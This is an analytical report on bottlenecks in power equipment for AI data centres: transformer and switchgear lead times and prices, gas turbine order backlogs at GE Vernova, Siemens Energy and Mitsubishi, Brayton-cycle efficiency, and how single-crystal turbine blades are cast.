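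The model assumes that transformer makers will keep roughly their past share of the copper available to electrical manufacturers, but they could probably outbid other users because copper is a small part of a transformer's price. By the study's figures, 1,000 MVA of ordinary transformers contains 66 tonnes of copper, and 1,000 MVA of data centre transformers contains 280 tonnes. Even at $15,000 a tonne, that copper would cost about $1 million and $4 million respectively, while large transformers of the same total capacity cost $30 million or more. When Yao and Dvorkin allowed 6.75% more copper, the total equipment shortfall fell by less than a tenth, and steel became the limit by 2030. Their study is better evidence that several materials could run short together than that copper alone will stop production.

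The study also forecasts that data centres could lack about half of the transformers and nearly two-thirds of the UPS capacity they need in 2027, even under moderate growth. But its model allocates supply to grid transformers first and data centre equipment last. In *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026), Dvorkin himself describes a different market, where well-funded data centre developers pay extra for speed and utilities have to outbid them. In that market, utilities and their customers would bear more of the shortage.

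### Lead times and prices

Published lead times often combine three classes of transformer. Power transformers are the large units at substations, including a data centre's main transformers. Generator step-up units (GSUs) serve power plants. Distribution transformers, such as pad-mounted and pole-mounted units, are much smaller and make up nearly 98% of American demand by number, so an average lead time across all units is a poor guide to the wait for a large one.

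The measured increase in lead times also depends on the starting point. Trapnell reports that lead times have risen from around six months to more than two years in about four years, a roughly fourfold increase. Wood Mackenzie's figures show a much smaller rise for power transformers, about two-thirds between the first quarter of 2022, when the lead time was already 78 weeks, and mid-2025. For 2021, Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* gives only an average across transformers, about 50 weeks.

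The table draws on these surveys and Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). The 2026 column comes from Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) and the fuller account of Rystad's findings in Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*. Rystad, another consultancy, gives ranges by size for Europe and North America, so its figures are not directly comparable with the earlier averages. A dash marks a class with no separate figure.

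| Equipment | Lead time, 2022 | Lead time, 2023–25 | Lead time, May 2026 | Price rise to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformer | 78 weeks | 128 weeks (mid-2025) | over 12 months above 20 MVA; over 24 months above 100 MVA | 77% since 2019 |
| Generator step-up transformer | — | 143 weeks (mid-2025) | — | 45% since 2019 |
| Distribution transformer | — | 46 weeks for three-phase pad-mounts (mid-2025) | — | 78–95% since 2019 |
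| High-voltage circuit breaker | under 66 weeks | 151 weeks (late 2023) | 2–3 years | 47% since 2021 (all breakers) |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | — | 44 weeks (all switchgear, mid-2025) | 24–32 weeks | 50% since 2021 |

Some buyers wait much longer. PwC analysts put the lead time for high-capacity units at up to four years, according to pv magazine (2026), and Rystad found cases of three to six years for the largest units.

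Even after these increases, transformers are cheap compared with the computers they supply. In an example from Wood Mackenzie, an American-made 20 MVA unit cost about $1.28 million in 2025, or $64,000 per MVA. In Europe, recent contracts for units of 50 to 100 MVA came to $30,000–35,000 per MVA. At the American rate, 1,000 MVA would cost $64 million, less than 0.2% of Epoch AI's cost estimate for Colossus 2.

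Data centre owners can pay a large premium to avoid a delay. tEDmag's *US Data Center Electrical Equipment Market Surges* reports that manufacturers have demanded 20% more from customers with year-old orders to keep the delivery date.

### Imports, tariffs and new factories

Imports supply about 80% of American power transformers and half of distribution transformers, according to Thomas and colleagues. Mexico, China, South Korea and Europe together provided 70% of imports of transformers above 100 MVA in 2025.

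Tariffs raise the cost of imported transformers and the materials that American factories need. In August 2025 the United States had 50% tariffs on steel, aluminium and many copper products, and began charging 50% on the steel and aluminium content of many kinds of electrical equipment. Wood Mackenzie calculated that a 20 MVA transformer would cost $1.41 million if an American factory imported the electrical steel, but $1.36 million if it imported a finished core, because cores from Canada and Mexico could enter duty-free. The steel tariff therefore gives transformer makers a reason to move core production abroad.

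Manufacturers are nevertheless building several large factories in the United States. The main projects in POWER magazine's *Transformers in 2026* and T&D World's *Hitachi Energy Selects Mississippi for $528M Transformer Factory* are:

| Factory | Investment | Main product | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | $150 million | Large power transformers | Early 2027 |
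| Eaton, South Carolina | $340 million | Three-phase transformers | 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | $457 million | Large power transformers | 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy, Gallman, Mississippi | $528 million | Power transformers of 10–160 MVA | 2029 |

The Virginia date looks optimistic. Hitachi broke ground only in June 2026, and WSLS's *Hitachi breaks ground on $457 million facility, 825 new jobs created* (2026) gives a construction time of around three years, which suggests completion in mid-2029.

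The Mississippi factory matters most for data centres because it will specialise in transformers of a size they use. Kearney and Kaneko, in *Hitachi Energy va investir 528 millions de dollars dans une nouvelle usine*, report that it could make dozens of transformers a year. A gigawatt site would need at least seven of the factory's largest units, a noticeable share of its yearly output.

Manufacturers can also convert a factory from making one scarce machine to making another. Siemens Energy is converting a gas turbine factory to make large transformers, according to Seiple, Hertz-Shargel and Flowers in *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions*.

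### What builders do while they wait

Developers reserve factory slots early and order for several projects at once. This works best with a standard design, because the buyer can send a transformer to whichever site is ready first. POWER magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code* quotes an adviser who recommends reserving capacity over several years and setting clear rules for substituting parts. Some buyers also refurbish old transformers, reusing the core or tank and replacing worn coils.

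Buyers can also turn to unfamiliar suppliers. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER magazine that there is no shortage and that he can deliver a standard substation transformer in 12 to 14 months. He blames utilities' approved-supplier lists for keeping buyers away from factories with spare capacity. Tarver profits from such sales, and his delivery time starts only after the customer approves the engineering drawings. But Rystad's findings partly support him. The Chinese manufacturer JSHP has reportedly delivered very large units to the United States within a year, while some Western factories quote three to six years. Projects that use Chinese equipment can lose their federal clean-energy tax credits, and a utility that takes on a new supplier needs to be confident that the transformer will last for decades.

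Utilities can also use dynamic rating to carry more power through transformers they already own. Operators set the load limit by the transformer's actual temperature, so it can carry more on a cold day. Yao and Dvorkin assumed this would cut the need for new transformers by 10%, which reduced the projected 2030 transformer shortage in their high-growth case from 14.5% to 5%.

### Is the shortage easing?

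The shortage of large transformers has probably stopped getting worse, but waits remain long. Rystad found that lead times and prices had largely levelled off over the year to May 2026, and it expects waits to start falling within another year. Average transformer and switchgear prices rose only 1–3% in 2025.

Rystad expects global transformer manufacturing capacity, which was 4,700 gigavolt-amperes (GVA, or thousand MVA) a year in 2025, to grow by more than 10% by 2028, with the United States accounting for at least 35% of the increase. That would add over 160 GVA to annual American capacity, more than the 107 GVA transformer shortage that Yao and Dvorkin forecast for 2030 under high growth. Their model covers the supply of materials rather than factory capacity, so new plants would close the gap only if they could also obtain enough steel, copper and skilled workers.

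Wood Mackenzie expects the annual shortage of generator step-up transformers to fall from 736 units in 2025 to 140 in 2030, partly because weaker federal support will reduce the number of new wind and solar farms. But it expects the shortage of three-phase pad-mounted transformers, which data centres buy in large numbers, to grow from about 27,500 units to 43,700. The average lead time for pad-mounted transformers rose from 30 to 46 weeks in one quarter of 2025, while lead times for large transformers were falling.

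## Gas turbines and the three companies that dominate them

Transformers only pass electricity on, so a data centre still needs a power plant. American utilities and data centre owners both want gas turbines, so a developer who leaves the grid queue to generate power on site has to queue with the utilities for turbines. Three companies dominate the market: GE Vernova, which split from General Electric in 2024, Germany's Siemens Energy and Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Reuters reported in November 2026 that all three say the AI boom has pushed orders beyond their production capacity.

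### How a gas turbine works

A gas turbine is much like a jet engine that turns a generator instead of pushing an aircraft. Air passes through three parts in turn:

1. The compressor, a series of spinning blades, draws in air and squeezes it to perhaps 20 times atmospheric pressure, which also heats it.
2. In the combustor, natural gas burns in the compressed air at nearly constant pressure and makes it much hotter.
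3. The hot gas expands through the turbine itself, which has its own rows of blades, and turns a shaft. The shaft drives both the compressor and the generator.

Engineers call the ideal version of this process the Brayton cycle. Its efficiency is the share of the fuel's heat that becomes useful work, and it depends on the pressure ratio *r*, the pressure after compression divided by the pressure before:

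Efficiency = 1 − 1 / r^((γ − 1)/γ)

Here γ is a property of the gas, about 1.4 for air, which makes the exponent about 0.286. At a pressure ratio of 20, r^0.286 is 2.35 and the ideal efficiency is 57.5%.

The temperature of the burning gas does not appear in the formula, but it largely determines how much power the machine produces. Compression multiplies the air's absolute temperature by 2.35, so air that enters at 27°C, or 300 kelvin (K, degrees above absolute zero), reaches 706 K. Expansion later divides the temperature of the burnt gas by the same number. For each kilogram of air, every kelvin of heating during compression or cooling during expansion corresponds to roughly one kilojoule (kJ) of work.

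| Per kilogram of air | Gas enters the turbine at 1,500 K (1,227°C) | Gas enters the turbine at 1,800 K (1,527°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Work from the turbine | 863 kJ | 1,035 kJ |
| Work the compressor uses | 406 kJ | 406 kJ |
| Work left for the generator | 457 kJ | 629 kJ |

The hotter gas yields 38% more output from the same air, because the compressor needs no more work. In the ideal cycle, fuel use also rises by 38%, so efficiency is unchanged. Real machines lose some work to friction and leakage. If the compressor and turbine each perform 90% as well as the ideal, efficiency is about 43% at the lower temperature and 46% at the higher one, so hotter gas also saves fuel per unit of electricity.

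Manufacturers run the gas as hot as the blades can withstand. In the largest models, the gas is hotter than the melting point of the blades' metal, and the first rows of blades survive only because of their internal cooling and the way foundries cast them.

Gas turbines also produce less power in hot weather, because they draw in roughly the same volume of air every second and warm air is less dense. A data centre's cooling load is highest on hot afternoons, so the owner has to size the plant by its output in that heat rather than its nameplate capacity.

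### Simple cycle and combined cycle

In the hotter example with losses, the exhaust leaves the turbine at almost 600°C. A simple-cycle plant releases it into the air, while a combined-cycle plant passes it through a boiler to make steam that drives a second turbine. If the gas turbine turns 40% of the fuel's heat into electricity and the steam turbine does the same with a third of the remaining heat, the plant's overall efficiency is 60%.

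| | Simple cycle | Combined cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Typical efficiency | about 40% | about 60% |
| Typical building time once equipment is available | one to two years | around three years |
| Output from one 400 MW gas turbine | 400 MW | about 600 MW |
| Yearly fuel for a constant 1 GW, with gas at $4 per million British thermal units | $300 million | $200 million |

The extra $100 million of fuel is about what a site like Colossus 2 would lose if its chips sat idle for five days. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) quotes Tobias Hang, Siemens Energy's head of investor relations, as saying that speed is "currently more critical than efficiency" and that customers willingly pay more for early delivery.

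Combined cycle is also attractive when turbines are scarce, because it produces 50% more power from each gas turbine. An owner can run the gas turbines alone at first and add the boiler and steam turbine later, if the site has space and the permit allows it.

### The three order books

Manufacturers' order figures are easy to misread. GE Vernova had 116 GW of gas equipment under contract at the end of June 2026. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, called the whole amount a backlog, but only 53 GW were firm orders. The other 63 GW were slot reservations, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026).

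The table combines those figures with others from S&P Global's report on Siemens Energy, Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026), and S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). A dash marks an item with no separate figure.

| | GE Vernova | Siemens Energy | Mitsubishi Heavy Industries |
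|---|---|---|---|
| Firm backlog, mid-2026 | 53 GW | 69 GW | 32 or 35 GW |
| Slot reservations | 63 GW in June | roughly 20–30 GW, implied by the total below | — |
| Latest total | 122 GW in September | 90–100 GW, expected for September | — |
| Yearly output | 20 GW | 15–16 GW | — |
| Planned expansion | 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 | 15 more medium-sized units | double the 2024 capacity |
| Delivery of new orders | 2030 to 2032 | in about three years | 2031 to 2034 |

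GE Vernova's total of firm gas turbine orders and reservations rose by 6 GW in the third quarter, and the company expected it to reach at least 130 GW by the end of the year (GE Vernova, 2026). It did not break down the new total in its results announcement.

Siemens Energy has more firm orders than GE Vernova despite its smaller total. From April to June it took orders for 15 GW and shipped 6 GW. At that rate, its 69 GW backlog would take just under three years to build, which matches the wait the company quotes. At the 15–16 GW it expects to deliver over the full year, the backlog would take about four and a half years. The three-year wait therefore holds only if Siemens Energy keeps up its fastest recent pace.

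Siemens Energy reported in November that orders at its gas division had risen 45.9% to €32.8 billion in the year to September, according to *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı*. That amount includes servicing and reflects higher prices, so the increase is not a measure of how many more turbines customers ordered.

Mitsubishi's order rate looks steadier. The company signed contracts for 31 large turbines in the last nine months of 2025, almost twice as many as a year earlier (Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, 2026). Jaffe reports another ten in the company's following first quarter, about the same pace, and gives its backlog as both 32 GW and 35 GW. In November the company raised its revenue forecast for the year from ¥5.4 trillion to ¥6 trillion, though much of its business is unrelated to turbines (RTTNews, *Mitsubishi Heavy Industries H1 Profit Climbs, Lifts FY26 Outlook;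 Bust Stock Drops*, 2026).

### When would GE Vernova's queue clear?

GE Vernova planned to reach an output of 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026. The table assumes that the company meets that plan and its later targets, builds everything under contract and serves customers in order. It also assumes an output of 27 GW in 2029, midway between the 2028 and 2030 targets, and no growth after 2030.

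| Period | Output | Left of the 116 GW |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2026 | 10 GW | 106 GW |
| 2027 | 20 GW | 86 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW | 62 GW |
| 2029 | 27 GW | 35 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 5 GW |
| 2031 | 30 GW | none, from about March |

With the expansion, the July 2026 queue would clear early in 2031. If output stayed at 20 GW a year, it would clear in the spring of 2032, so the expansion shortens the wait by only about a year. The 53 GW of firm orders alone would be finished around the end of 2028, so a new customer's wait depends heavily on how many reservations turn into orders.

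By the end of September, with 122 GW under contract, the clearing date had moved to the middle of 2031, and it is likely to move again. In December, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors that he expected to sign contracts for 15 to 20 GW in the fourth quarter and to have at least 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*, an automated news report. He said this would leave the company effectively sold out through 2032. A customer who signed at the end of 2027 would therefore wait at least five years.

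The wait was much shorter in April 2025. Buyers who ordered then could expect delivery in 2028, according to Energy Connects' *Booming Power Demand Means Longer Wait for GE Vernova Customers* (2025).

### World orders against capacity

Customers worldwide now order more than 100 GW of gas turbines a year, according to a Wood Mackenzie figure cited by Reuters. Factories can make an estimated 60 to 70 GW a year, so at these rates the queue grows by at least 30 to 40 GW annually. In the decade before the pandemic, demand averaged only 30 GW a year, Mitsubishi Power's regional head Javier Cavada told S&P Global.

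Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expect gas turbine manufacturing capacity to rise to around 87 GW a year in 2028 and demand to reach 129 GW, according to Reuters. The gap would be 42 GW, slightly wider than now, even though factories would be making at least a quarter more.

Almost all of that gap comes from data centres. Jefferies expects their demand in the United States to rise from nearly 17 GW this year to over 50 GW by 2028. Without that demand, the world would need less than 80 GW in 2028, which factories could supply. Siemens Energy divides the market differently but reaches a similar result, expecting demand of 110 to 120 GW a year, of which 70 to 80 GW is a "base market" that owes much to countries replacing coal with gas. Data centres' true share is probably higher than either estimate shows, because some utilities also order turbines to supply them.

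Published waiting times for American buyers range from about three to six years. Aurora Tenorio, an analyst at Wood Mackenzie, told Reuters that delivery in the United States now takes six years on average, but she also said that negotiations focus on 2030 and 2031, only four to five years away. Cavada gives five years or more, and PJM has reported three to four. For a large turbine ordered at the end of 2026, four to five years is a reasonable planning figure. A buyer who pays a premium may get one sooner, and some developers avoid the wait by using refurbished machines or aeroderivative turbines.

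### The price of a turbine and the price of a plant

Reuters cites a price of $2 million to $2.5 million per megawatt for new turbines, from the consultancy Aurora Energy Research. This cannot be the average price of the turbine alone, because Reuters also values the world's turbine supply at about $25 billion a year, or roughly $0.4 million per megawatt if spread over 60 to 70 GW.

The higher figure is closer to the cost of a finished combined-cycle plant, which also needs a boiler, a steam turbine, transformers, foundations and several years of labour. At Aurora's price, PJM's estimate of $2.5 billion for a large plant would pay for 1,000 to 1,250 MW, which is a normal size for such a plant. The gas turbine would then be about a sixth of the total cost.

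Both numbers are rough. The $25 billion probably reflects many contracts signed before prices rose, and smaller turbines cost more per megawatt. A dealer told Reuters that two new 14.5 MW turbines would cost about $35 million, or $1.2 million per megawatt.

GE Vernova's new contracts cost 10–20% more than comparable ones at the end of 2025, according to MarketBeat. If the turbine is a sixth of a plant's cost, this adds only 2–3% to the total. Even at twice the average price, a gigawatt of turbines would cost $800 million, about 2% of the cost of Colossus 2. High prices are more likely to deter utilities than data centre developers, because utilities' customers pay for the plant over decades.

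### Why the manufacturers expand cautiously

The turbine makers have twice been left with far more capacity than they could use, so they are not building factories as fast as they could, even though buyers readily accept their prices.

In the late 1990s, as the United States opened its wholesale electricity markets to competition, independent power developers ordered many turbines, often before they had sites for them. They built well over 150 GW of gas plants in the first half of the 2000s. So many plants opened at once that electricity prices fell, while gas prices rose. After the energy trader Enron collapsed in December 2001, lenders withdrew. Developers cancelled orders or resold turbines they had never installed, and several of the largest developers went bankrupt.

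Demand was weak again in the 2010s. In late 2017 General Electric and Siemens, which then owned the turbine businesses, together announced almost 19,000 job cuts, mostly in power generation. A manufacturer that had expanded to meet demand of 100 GW a year would have had two-thirds of its factory idle.

GE Vernova is now adding machines to its existing factories instead of building new factories. Turbomachinery Magazine reports that the company had installed about 325 machines by the middle of 2026 and expected to reach 400 by the end of the year. Strazik says each machine typically needs another six to twelve months to reach its planned output. According to Jaffe, BNP Paribas analyst Moses Sutton said the final step to 30 GW would depend on whether the company secures enough future orders.

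The companies could afford to expand faster. GE Vernova's board doubled its share repurchase programme to $20 billion in October, and Siemens Energy plans to buy back up to €9 billion of shares by 2030, according to Reuters' *Siemens Energy erfreut Anleger mit Dividenden-Sprung* (2026). But they have a commercial reason to expand slowly, since a shortage supports prices. They also depend on outside suppliers for many parts, and a larger assembly hall is of little use without enough cast blades.

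The makers' exposure to AI is hard to measure. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, puts data centre orders for turbines and grid equipment at about €15 billion, or 9.1% of the company's total backlog, according to TASR's *Zisk koncernu Siemens Energy sa viac ako zdvojnásobil*. The backlog also includes wind turbines and long service contracts, so data centres could account for a considerably higher share of new gas turbines. cash.ch's *Hoher Strombedarf* reports that the company's shares had fallen on fears of stricter AI regulation in the United States.

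A fall in AI demand would not leave every slot empty. Bruch said in August that heavy buying by data centres and American customers had led many other customers to postpone decisions, and some of them would presumably return. Large deposits also protect manufacturers. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, has ordered just under 8 GW from GE Vernova for a single site in Ohio, more than 6% of everything the manufacturer has under contract. Strazik says GE Vernova has already collected over half that contract's value, although it does not expect shipments to increase much until 2028.

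Reservations are the less secure part of the order book. A developer may reserve a slot before it has a tenant, a permit or a gas supply, or reserve extra slots in the hope of reselling them. Texas found similar behaviour in its queue for grid connections. No public figure shows how many turbine slots belong to such buyers. GE Vernova converted 10 GW of reservations into firm orders from April to June 2026, and Siemens Energy aims to convert its own within six to twelve months on average.

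Strazik expects GE Vernova to have at least 90 GW of firm orders at the end of 2027. If the company ships 30 GW between July 2026 and then, it will need about 67 GW of new firm orders to reach that total, slightly more than all the reservations it held in June. If far fewer reservations become firm orders, many of them were probably speculative.

### Signs that the shortage could ease

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, has warned that turbine orders may be at a temporary peak. GE Vernova's contracted total grew by 6 GW in the third quarter, down from 16 GW in the second, a slowdown that Industrial Info Resources noted in *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*. But Strazik expects 15 to 20 GW in the fourth quarter, which would reverse most of that slowdown. He told investors that the timing of orders is uneven, so one weak quarter is poor evidence of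 a peak.

His forecast that GE Vernova's queue will reach at least 150 GW by the end of 2027 is more informative. If the company signs 15 to 20 GW in the fourth quarter of 2026 and ships 5 GW, it will finish that year with 132 to 137 GW. Reaching 150 GW a year later, while shipping 20 GW, would require 33 to 38 GW of new contracts. That is about 9 GW a quarter, roughly half the rate he expects for the end of 2026. The slowdown could be smaller, since 150 GW is a minimum, and it may only reflect the company's unwillingness to sell slots for 2033 so early. Even at 9 GW a quarter, new contracts would exceed shipments by at least 13 GW over the year, so the queue would keep growing.

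Waits will start to fall only when factories produce more turbines than customers order. On Jefferies' figures, that does not happen by 2028. If American data centres ordered no more in 2028 than they do now, world demand would be about 95 GW against 87 GW of capacity, and the queue would almost stop growing. Manufacturers would still need years to build the turbines already on order.

Cancellations would shorten the queue faster. If a third of the reservations GE Vernova held in June 2026 fell through and nobody took the slots, its queue would clear in mid-2030 instead of early 2031, bringing the next delivery forward by about eight months.

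## How a turbine blade is cast

Cancelled orders would shorten the queue for turbines, but manufacturers would still need cast blades and vanes for each one they build. Two EPRI experts say in POWER's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix* that hot-section blades and rotor forgings have become the main bottlenecks. Manufacturers have shipped some large turbines without rotors or blades and installed those parts later on site.

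The blades are slow to make because each is a hollow casting with passages for cooling air, and the most demanding ones are a single crystal of metal. A mistake at almost any step can turn the blade into scrap.

### Heat, load and creep

The first row of blades is exposed to the hottest gas, which has just left the combustor. *On the Fabrication of Metallic Single Crystal Turbine Blades* (Angel and Basak, 2020) gives a typical temperature of more than 1,650°C for the turbine section of an aircraft engine. The nickel alloys in the blades melt at roughly 1,300 to 1,400°C. Cooling air and a ceramic coating keep the metal from melting, but it still runs at about 90% of its melting temperature.

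The blades also carry a heavy load. A large turbine connected directly to an American generator turns at 3,600 revolutions a minute. At that speed, the centrifugal force on a blade 1.2 metres from the centre of the shaft is about 17,000 times its weight, so a 3 kg blade would pull on its root as hard as a hanging load of 50 tonnes.

Hot metal under a steady load stretches slowly, even when the load is far too small to deform it at once. Engineers call this creep. A blade that creeps too far rubs against the casing or cracks. To estimate how long a part will last, engineers often use the Larson–Miller relation. For a given alloy and load, it treats this quantity as fixed:

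T × (C + log t)

T is the metal's temperature in kelvin, t is the time to failure in hours, the logarithm is to base 10, and C is a constant, about 20 for many alloys. Suppose a part lasts 25,000 hours, nearly three years of continuous running, at 1,200 K (927°C). The logarithm of 25,000 is 4.40, so the quantity is 1,200 × (20 + 4.40), or about 29,280. At 1,220 K, C + log t must equal 24.0 to give the same result, so log t is 4.0 and the part lasts about 10,000 hours.

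| Metal temperature | Life of the example part |
|---|---|
| 1,180 K | 65,000 hours |
| 1,200 K | 25,000 hours |
| 1,210 K | 16,000 hours |
| 1,220 K | 10,000 hours |

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real blade. In the example, a rise of less than 2% in absolute temperature shortens the part's life by 60%, so a partly blocked cooling passage could ruin an otherwise sound blade. Blades in power-station turbines have to last much longer than those in aircraft engines, and the same relation explains why designers usually run them cooler. Price and Mueller describe this choice in *ATS Land Based Turbine Casting Initiative*, drawing on their work at the casting company Howmet in the 1990s.

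### Superalloys and single crystals

Nickel superalloys stay strong close to their melting point, mainly because they contain tiny particles called gamma-prime. These particles are nickel combined with aluminium or titanium, and can make up as much as 70% of the metal's volume. Metal deforms when faults in its rows of atoms, called dislocations, move through the crystal. The different atoms in gamma-prime follow a fixed pattern, and a dislocation needs extra force to cut through a particle because it disrupts that pattern. The particles therefore slow creep.

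A widely used blade alloy, CMSX-4, contains nine elements besides nickel. Chromium protects it from corrosion, tungsten and tantalum slow creep, and rhenium stops the gamma-prime particles from growing too coarse. Too much of some of these elements makes brittle plates form in the metal, so finding a good balance takes time. *On the Fabrication of Metallic Single Crystal Turbine Blades* reports that CMSX-4 took more than a decade to develop.

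Most solid metal consists of many small crystals, or grains, whose rows of atoms point in different directions. At high temperatures grains can slide along their boundaries. Cracks and corrosion also start there, according to Machine Design's *Single Crystal Turbine Blades Earn ASME Milestone Status*. Foundries can control the grains in three ways:

| Structure | Grain boundaries | Temperature gain in creep strength | Fatigue life |
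|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (equiaxed) | In all directions | — | — |
| Directionally solidified | Mostly along the length of the blade | About 23°C over ordinary | About 10 times ordinary |
| Single crystal | None | Over 35°C more than directionally solidified | 2–3 times directionally solidified |

In a directionally solidified blade, the grains run in the same direction as the centrifugal pull, so few grain boundaries lie across that pull. If one alloy can run 35°C hotter than another for the same life, the Larson–Miller relation with C = 20 implies that it would last about five times as long at 1,200 K.

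The figures in the table come from Angel and Basak's review. For the first improvement they compare two forms of the same alloy, but for the second they compare two different alloys, so part of the second gain comes from the change in composition. The single-crystal structure helps make the better composition possible. Ordinary alloys need carbon and boron to strengthen their grain boundaries, and both elements lower the melting point. A single-crystal alloy has no grain boundaries, so most of the carbon and boron can be left out.

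If a grain boundary forms in a single-crystal casting anyway, it is especially weak. Ma (2018), in *Novel casting processes for single-crystal turbine blades of superalloys*, rates a single-crystal casting with a stray grain as worse than an ordinary casting. Ordinary and directionally solidified castings remain practical for many parts, so manufacturers do not need single crystals in every row of blades.

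### Making the core and the mould

Foundries make turbine blades by investment casting. They first make a ceramic core in the shape of the blade's cooling passages, which are too winding to machine out of a solid blade. They then form a wax copy of the blade around the core, build a ceramic mould around the wax, melt out the wax and pour in metal.

A core starts as ceramic powder mixed with liquid and a binder. Workers inject the mixture into a die, let it set, and then dry and fire it. The core has to keep its shape in liquid metal at around 1,500°C but give way as the metal cools and shrinks around it. A core that is too strong can crack the casting or cause extra grains to form, while one that is too weak can break before the metal has set.

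*GE Casting Project*, by Gigliotti, Huang and colleagues, describes General Electric's attempt in the late 1990s to replace the usual silica cores with alumina. Silica shrinks further during casting, and its crystal structure changes destructively as it cools. The best alumina mixture shrank by 0.5% during production, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. Over the length of the 42 cm prototype, that deviation is almost half a millimetre, a noticeable error when the metal walls in the team's casting trials were only about 4 to 6 mm thick.

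The foundry places the finished core in a metal die and injects wax around it. Workers push fine wires, typically of palladium alloy, through the wax until the wires touch the core. These wires hold the core in place once the wax is gone. A blade about 5 cm thick needs 7 to 10 of them.

If the core bends or moves, one wall of the blade becomes too thin and the opposite wall too thick. Price and Mueller report an experiment in which the core broke through the airfoil wall in 18 of 36 castings. Howmet was trying to cast as a single crystal a Westinghouse blade that normally had ordinary grains, and was deliberately varying the process, so half is not a normal reject rate. But core shift was clearly a serious problem in the change to single crystals.

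Next, workers dip the wax pattern into a ceramic slurry, cover it with ceramic sand and let it dry. They repeat this until the shell is thick enough, then melt out the wax with steam and fire the shell to strengthen it. A thick shell holds the metal safely but traps heat, which makes it harder to control how the metal freezes.

If the shell fails, molten metal runs out. Gigliotti and colleagues lost metal in their first two attempts to cast a large power-station blade with an experimental cooling method, and got only about 13 cm and 25 cm of the airfoil. They completed the third after lowering the mould and metal temperatures.

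### Growing a single crystal

To cast the blade, the foundry puts the mould on a cold metal plate inside a vacuum furnace, heats it above the alloy's melting point and pours in the metal. The vacuum keeps oxygen and other impurities away from the alloy. The crystal then grows in four stages:

1. Metal touching the cold plate freezes into many small grains.
2. The furnace lowers the mould a few millimetres a minute through a heat shield, called a baffle, into a cooler chamber. The metal freezes from the bottom up, and grains that line up well with the flow of heat crowd out the others.
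3. The surviving grains reach the grain selector, a narrow spiral passage below the blade. Only one grain gets through.
4. That grain grows into the blade and, if nothing goes wrong, fills it to the top.

Foundries can also start from a seed, a piece of crystal whose orientation they know. A selector controls only which way the crystal points along the blade, while a seed also sets its rotation about that axis. Part of the seed must stay solid in the furnace so that the new crystal grows from it in the same orientation.

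The foundry cannot save much time by lowering the mould faster, because the boundary between solid and liquid metal should stay roughly level and close to the baffle. If the mould moves too quickly, this boundary sinks into the cooler chamber and curves, and the crystal starts to grow sideways.

#### Stray grains

A stray grain is a crystal that forms separately from the main crystal and points in a different direction. It usually appears at the edge of the platform, the flat shelf between the airfoil and the root. The thin edge cools quickly, while the thicker metal where the platform meets the airfoil stays hot and delays the main crystal's growth toward the edge. Liquid at the edge can then cool well below its freezing point before the main crystal arrives, and a new grain forms there.

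Alloys differ in how much of this undercooling they tolerate. Ma describes one that could tolerate only about 10°C and formed three stray grains on a single platform. Another could tolerate more than 50°C, and similar blades made from it had no stray grains, though they did have tiny misaligned grains in the coldest corners, where branches of the main crystal had broken off.

One remedy is to attach a piece of graphite to the mould beside the hot spot, so that heat escapes faster and the main crystal can reach the edge in time. In trials, this raised the share of acceptable blades from 37% to 100%. Blades with and without graphite shared the same mould cluster, which makes the comparison fair. But both figures are experimental, and a factory would also lose blades for other reasons.

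#### Freckles

Freckles are chains of small grains that form where liquid metal flows through the partly frozen zone. As the alloy freezes, its crystals grow branches like those of a fir tree. Heavy elements such as tungsten and rhenium collect in the branches, which leaves the liquid between them rich in light elements such as aluminium. This liquid is lighter than the liquid above it, so it rises in plumes. The flow partly melts the branches and carries off fragments, which become new grains.

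*Modelling freckles and spurious grain formation in directionally solidified superalloy castings* calls freckles intolerable defects in single-crystal blades. Heat treatment cannot remove them, so the foundry has to prevent them during casting, usually by cooling the metal faster.

Rhenium improves an alloy's creep strength but makes freckles more likely. *Computational Materials Design of Castable SX NI-Based Superalloys for IGT Blade Components* describes an alloy that the materials company QuesTek developed with 1% rhenium instead of the usual 3%. In casting trials of large shapes, the new alloy had no casting defects, while a standard alloy had both freckles and misaligned grains under nominally identical conditions. QuesTek was testing its own product, and the trial shapes were simpler than a hollow blade, but the result agrees with the known mechanism.

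Smaller faults can start just above the selector, where the crystal suddenly has room to spread. Its branches may tilt slightly relative to each other, forming low-angle boundaries that can run through the whole root and into the airfoil. *Defect Creation in the Root of Single-Crystalline Turbine Blades* describes these boundaries as difficult or impossible to remove later.

### From rough casting to finished blade

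Workers break off the shell, cut away the selector and the channels that fed in the metal, and dissolve the core with a hot caustic solution. Core removal is slow because the solution has to move through narrow passages. Gigliotti and colleagues estimated from partial trials that removing an alumina core from a large second-stage blade would take 24 to 150 hours. PCC Airfoils, another casting company, estimated 50 hours from a trial. Any ceramic that remains can block the cooling air.

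A knock or heavy grinding at this stage can spoil the crystal, because it leaves strain in the metal and new grains can grow from the strained area when the blade gets hot. Staff at three Howmet factories told Price and Mueller that this recrystallisation was the main cause of scrap during the removal of moulds and feed channels. Most of this work was manual, and Howmet was looking into automating it.

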